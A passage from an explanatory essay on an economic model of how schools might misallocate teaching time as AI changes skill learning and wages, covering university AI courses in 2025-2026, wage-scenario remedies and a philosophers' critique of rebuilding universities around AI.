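Light also found that the overlap between college courses and what AI can do has grown over the past decade, mostly because data analysis has spread to more subjects. Peterson predicts this shift, but it began years before generative AI could teach anyone, so AI's usefulness as a teacher can't have started it. Employer demand is a more likely cause.

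Students who choose their own courses can also resist a naive planner. American students are now leaving computer science, even though AI tutors can help them learn it. So the immediate danger at colleges may be that students overreact to bad news about jobs. A school authority that sets one timetable for every 14-year-old is much more like Peterson's planner.

### What universities did in 2025 and 2026

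*Computer science enrollment is plunging, but AI is taking over the rest* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that American universities have mostly responded by teaching about AI in other subjects. In 2025, Ohio State University introduced a plan for every student, starting with the class of 2029, to graduate "fluent" in using AI in their own field. The University of Florida offers more than 200 courses related to AI across its 16 colleges, and reports that 71 per cent of students who graduated in spring 2026 had taken at least one.

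Colby College in Maine ran an eight-week summer programme for 30 students from 23 majors and required no programming experience. The students spent the first half on the basics of AI and its ethics, then worked in mixed teams on projects such as a tool that checks legal citations. David Watts, who directs the college's AI institute, still expects engineers to need programming, partly so they can tell when AI is wrong.

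Schools offer these courses partly because students want them. Fortune (2026) describes a psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth University who had no coding background and is now minoring in AI to stand out to graduate schools.

These courses don't fit neatly into the model, because using AI is neither the skill that AI replaces nor one that AI leaves unaffected. Learning to check an AI system's reading of patient data may give a psychologist an advantage for years, but learning a particular product's menus may help only until the next update. Enrolment figures can't show which of these a course teaches. One course is also a small part of a degree, so even a useless one would waste far less time than the naive planner's extra 154 hours of programming.

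### Wage forecasts, accreditation and balanced curricula

Peterson's first remedy is to give schools better information about future pay. Labour ministries and industry associations could publish several scenarios for each skill, with the uncertainty clearly marked. He warns against using a single forecast to judge schools, because officials would then have a reason to manipulate it.

The 800-hour example shows why scenarios might work better than a single forecast. In every row, AI makes programming 50 per cent easier to learn, and each loss is measured as a share of the best possible pay from the two skills.

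| What the planner expects | Time on programming | Loss if programming pay falls by 40% | Loss if it doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall in pay | 69% | 3.1% | None |
| A 20% fall | 59% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| A 40% fall | 45% | None | 3.1% |
| Leaves the timetable alone | 50% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

A planner who acts on a forecast of a 40 per cent fall in pay that never comes loses as much as one who ignores a real fall of that size. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists relied on such a forecast. A planner who prepares for a 20 per cent fall loses no more than about 1 per cent, whether or not the 40 per cent fall happens. Schools could therefore benefit from knowing roughly which way pay will move, even if nobody can predict its level.

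His second remedy targets persistence and similar traits. Accreditors could require schools and colleges to show that students develop resilience and learn to communicate well, and governments could tie some grants to the same goal. This would be easier than inventing a tax on harmful software because it would use existing institutions. But schools neglect these traits partly because they are hard to measure. Without a good measure, schools might satisfy accreditors by writing policies on resilience without changing how they teach.

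Governments could also require a balanced curriculum, which is the simplest protection against the naive planner. An even split loses very little if pay falls by 40 per cent. If AI doubled learning productivity in programming and pay for it did not fall, students would lose about 5 per cent under an even split. Peterson therefore suggests reviewing the rules when the pay for a skill changes. Such reviews would always come late, but a late correction can avoid most of the loss, as the example of the planner using five-year-old wages shows.

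He offers no evidence that any of these policies has worked. Nor has anyone shown that schools make the mistake he describes, although he lists ways to look for it. He predicts that schools with weak ties to industry will spend more and more time on skills that employers are expected to want less. Finding this would be useful evidence, especially if schools with strong ties didn't do the same. He also predicts that schools will adopt AI tools most for skills with declining pay. That would be weaker evidence, since a fully informed school might also use AI most for the skills it teaches best.

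A school could also keep the subject and change what students learn in it. Frank and colleagues suggest that courses in exposed skills should emphasize checking and evaluating AI's work more. In a programming course, students might spend less time writing routine functions and more time finding faults in programs that AI wrote. The same 400 hours would teach a different skill, with its own wage. Peterson's model can't represent this choice because it assumes that each subject teaches one fixed skill.

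### Whether to rebuild universities around AI

Some economists want universities to reorganise themselves to prepare students for work with AI. *Reshaping universities to suit the untested AI economy is wrong* (Belic and Maheshwari, 2026) is a reply by two philosophers. They say the view's strongest supporters believe that universities already harm students by teaching them counterproductive skills.

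Belic and Maheshwari argue that nobody knows which AI skills employers will reward in five years. If AI companies automate the work that people now do alongside AI, students will have trained for jobs that no longer exist. This is Peterson's worry applied to AI skills. Belic and Maheshwari would rather universities invest in durable abilities such as critical reasoning.

That advice is uncertain too, because critical thinking is among the skills that Althoff and Reichardt's language models predicted AI would make less necessary. Pay for it might not hold up any better than pay for programming. Belic and Maheshwari argue that citizens need independent thought to vote and make moral decisions, regardless of its value to employers. This is a firmer reason to protect some time for teaching it, but universities would still have to decide how much.

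They also see a dilemma in the phrase "AI skills". If it means judging what AI produces, students first need knowledge of their own, which universities already teach. If it means operating particular tools, employers know better what they need and should do the training. But a firm has little reason to pay for training that an employee can take to a rival. Universities could also change what they teach, because a law student may know contract law well and still need practice at finding the one invented precedent in a fluent AI-written brief.

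Belic and Maheshwari want university students to experiment with AI and learn how it fails, how it affects privacy and how employers use it to monitor staff. They think a separate course would be enough for some disciplines. Florida and Colby already offer something similar, so the disagreement is about whether AI should also reshape the rest of the degree.

They also object to the influence of AI companies, such as when OpenAI's vice-president of education advises universities on their purpose. They think students, educators, policymakers and civil society should decide what that purpose is. Peterson's model suggests a narrower reason for caution, which is that a company selling teaching software earns the same from each licence whether or not the skill it teaches will still pay when the students graduate.
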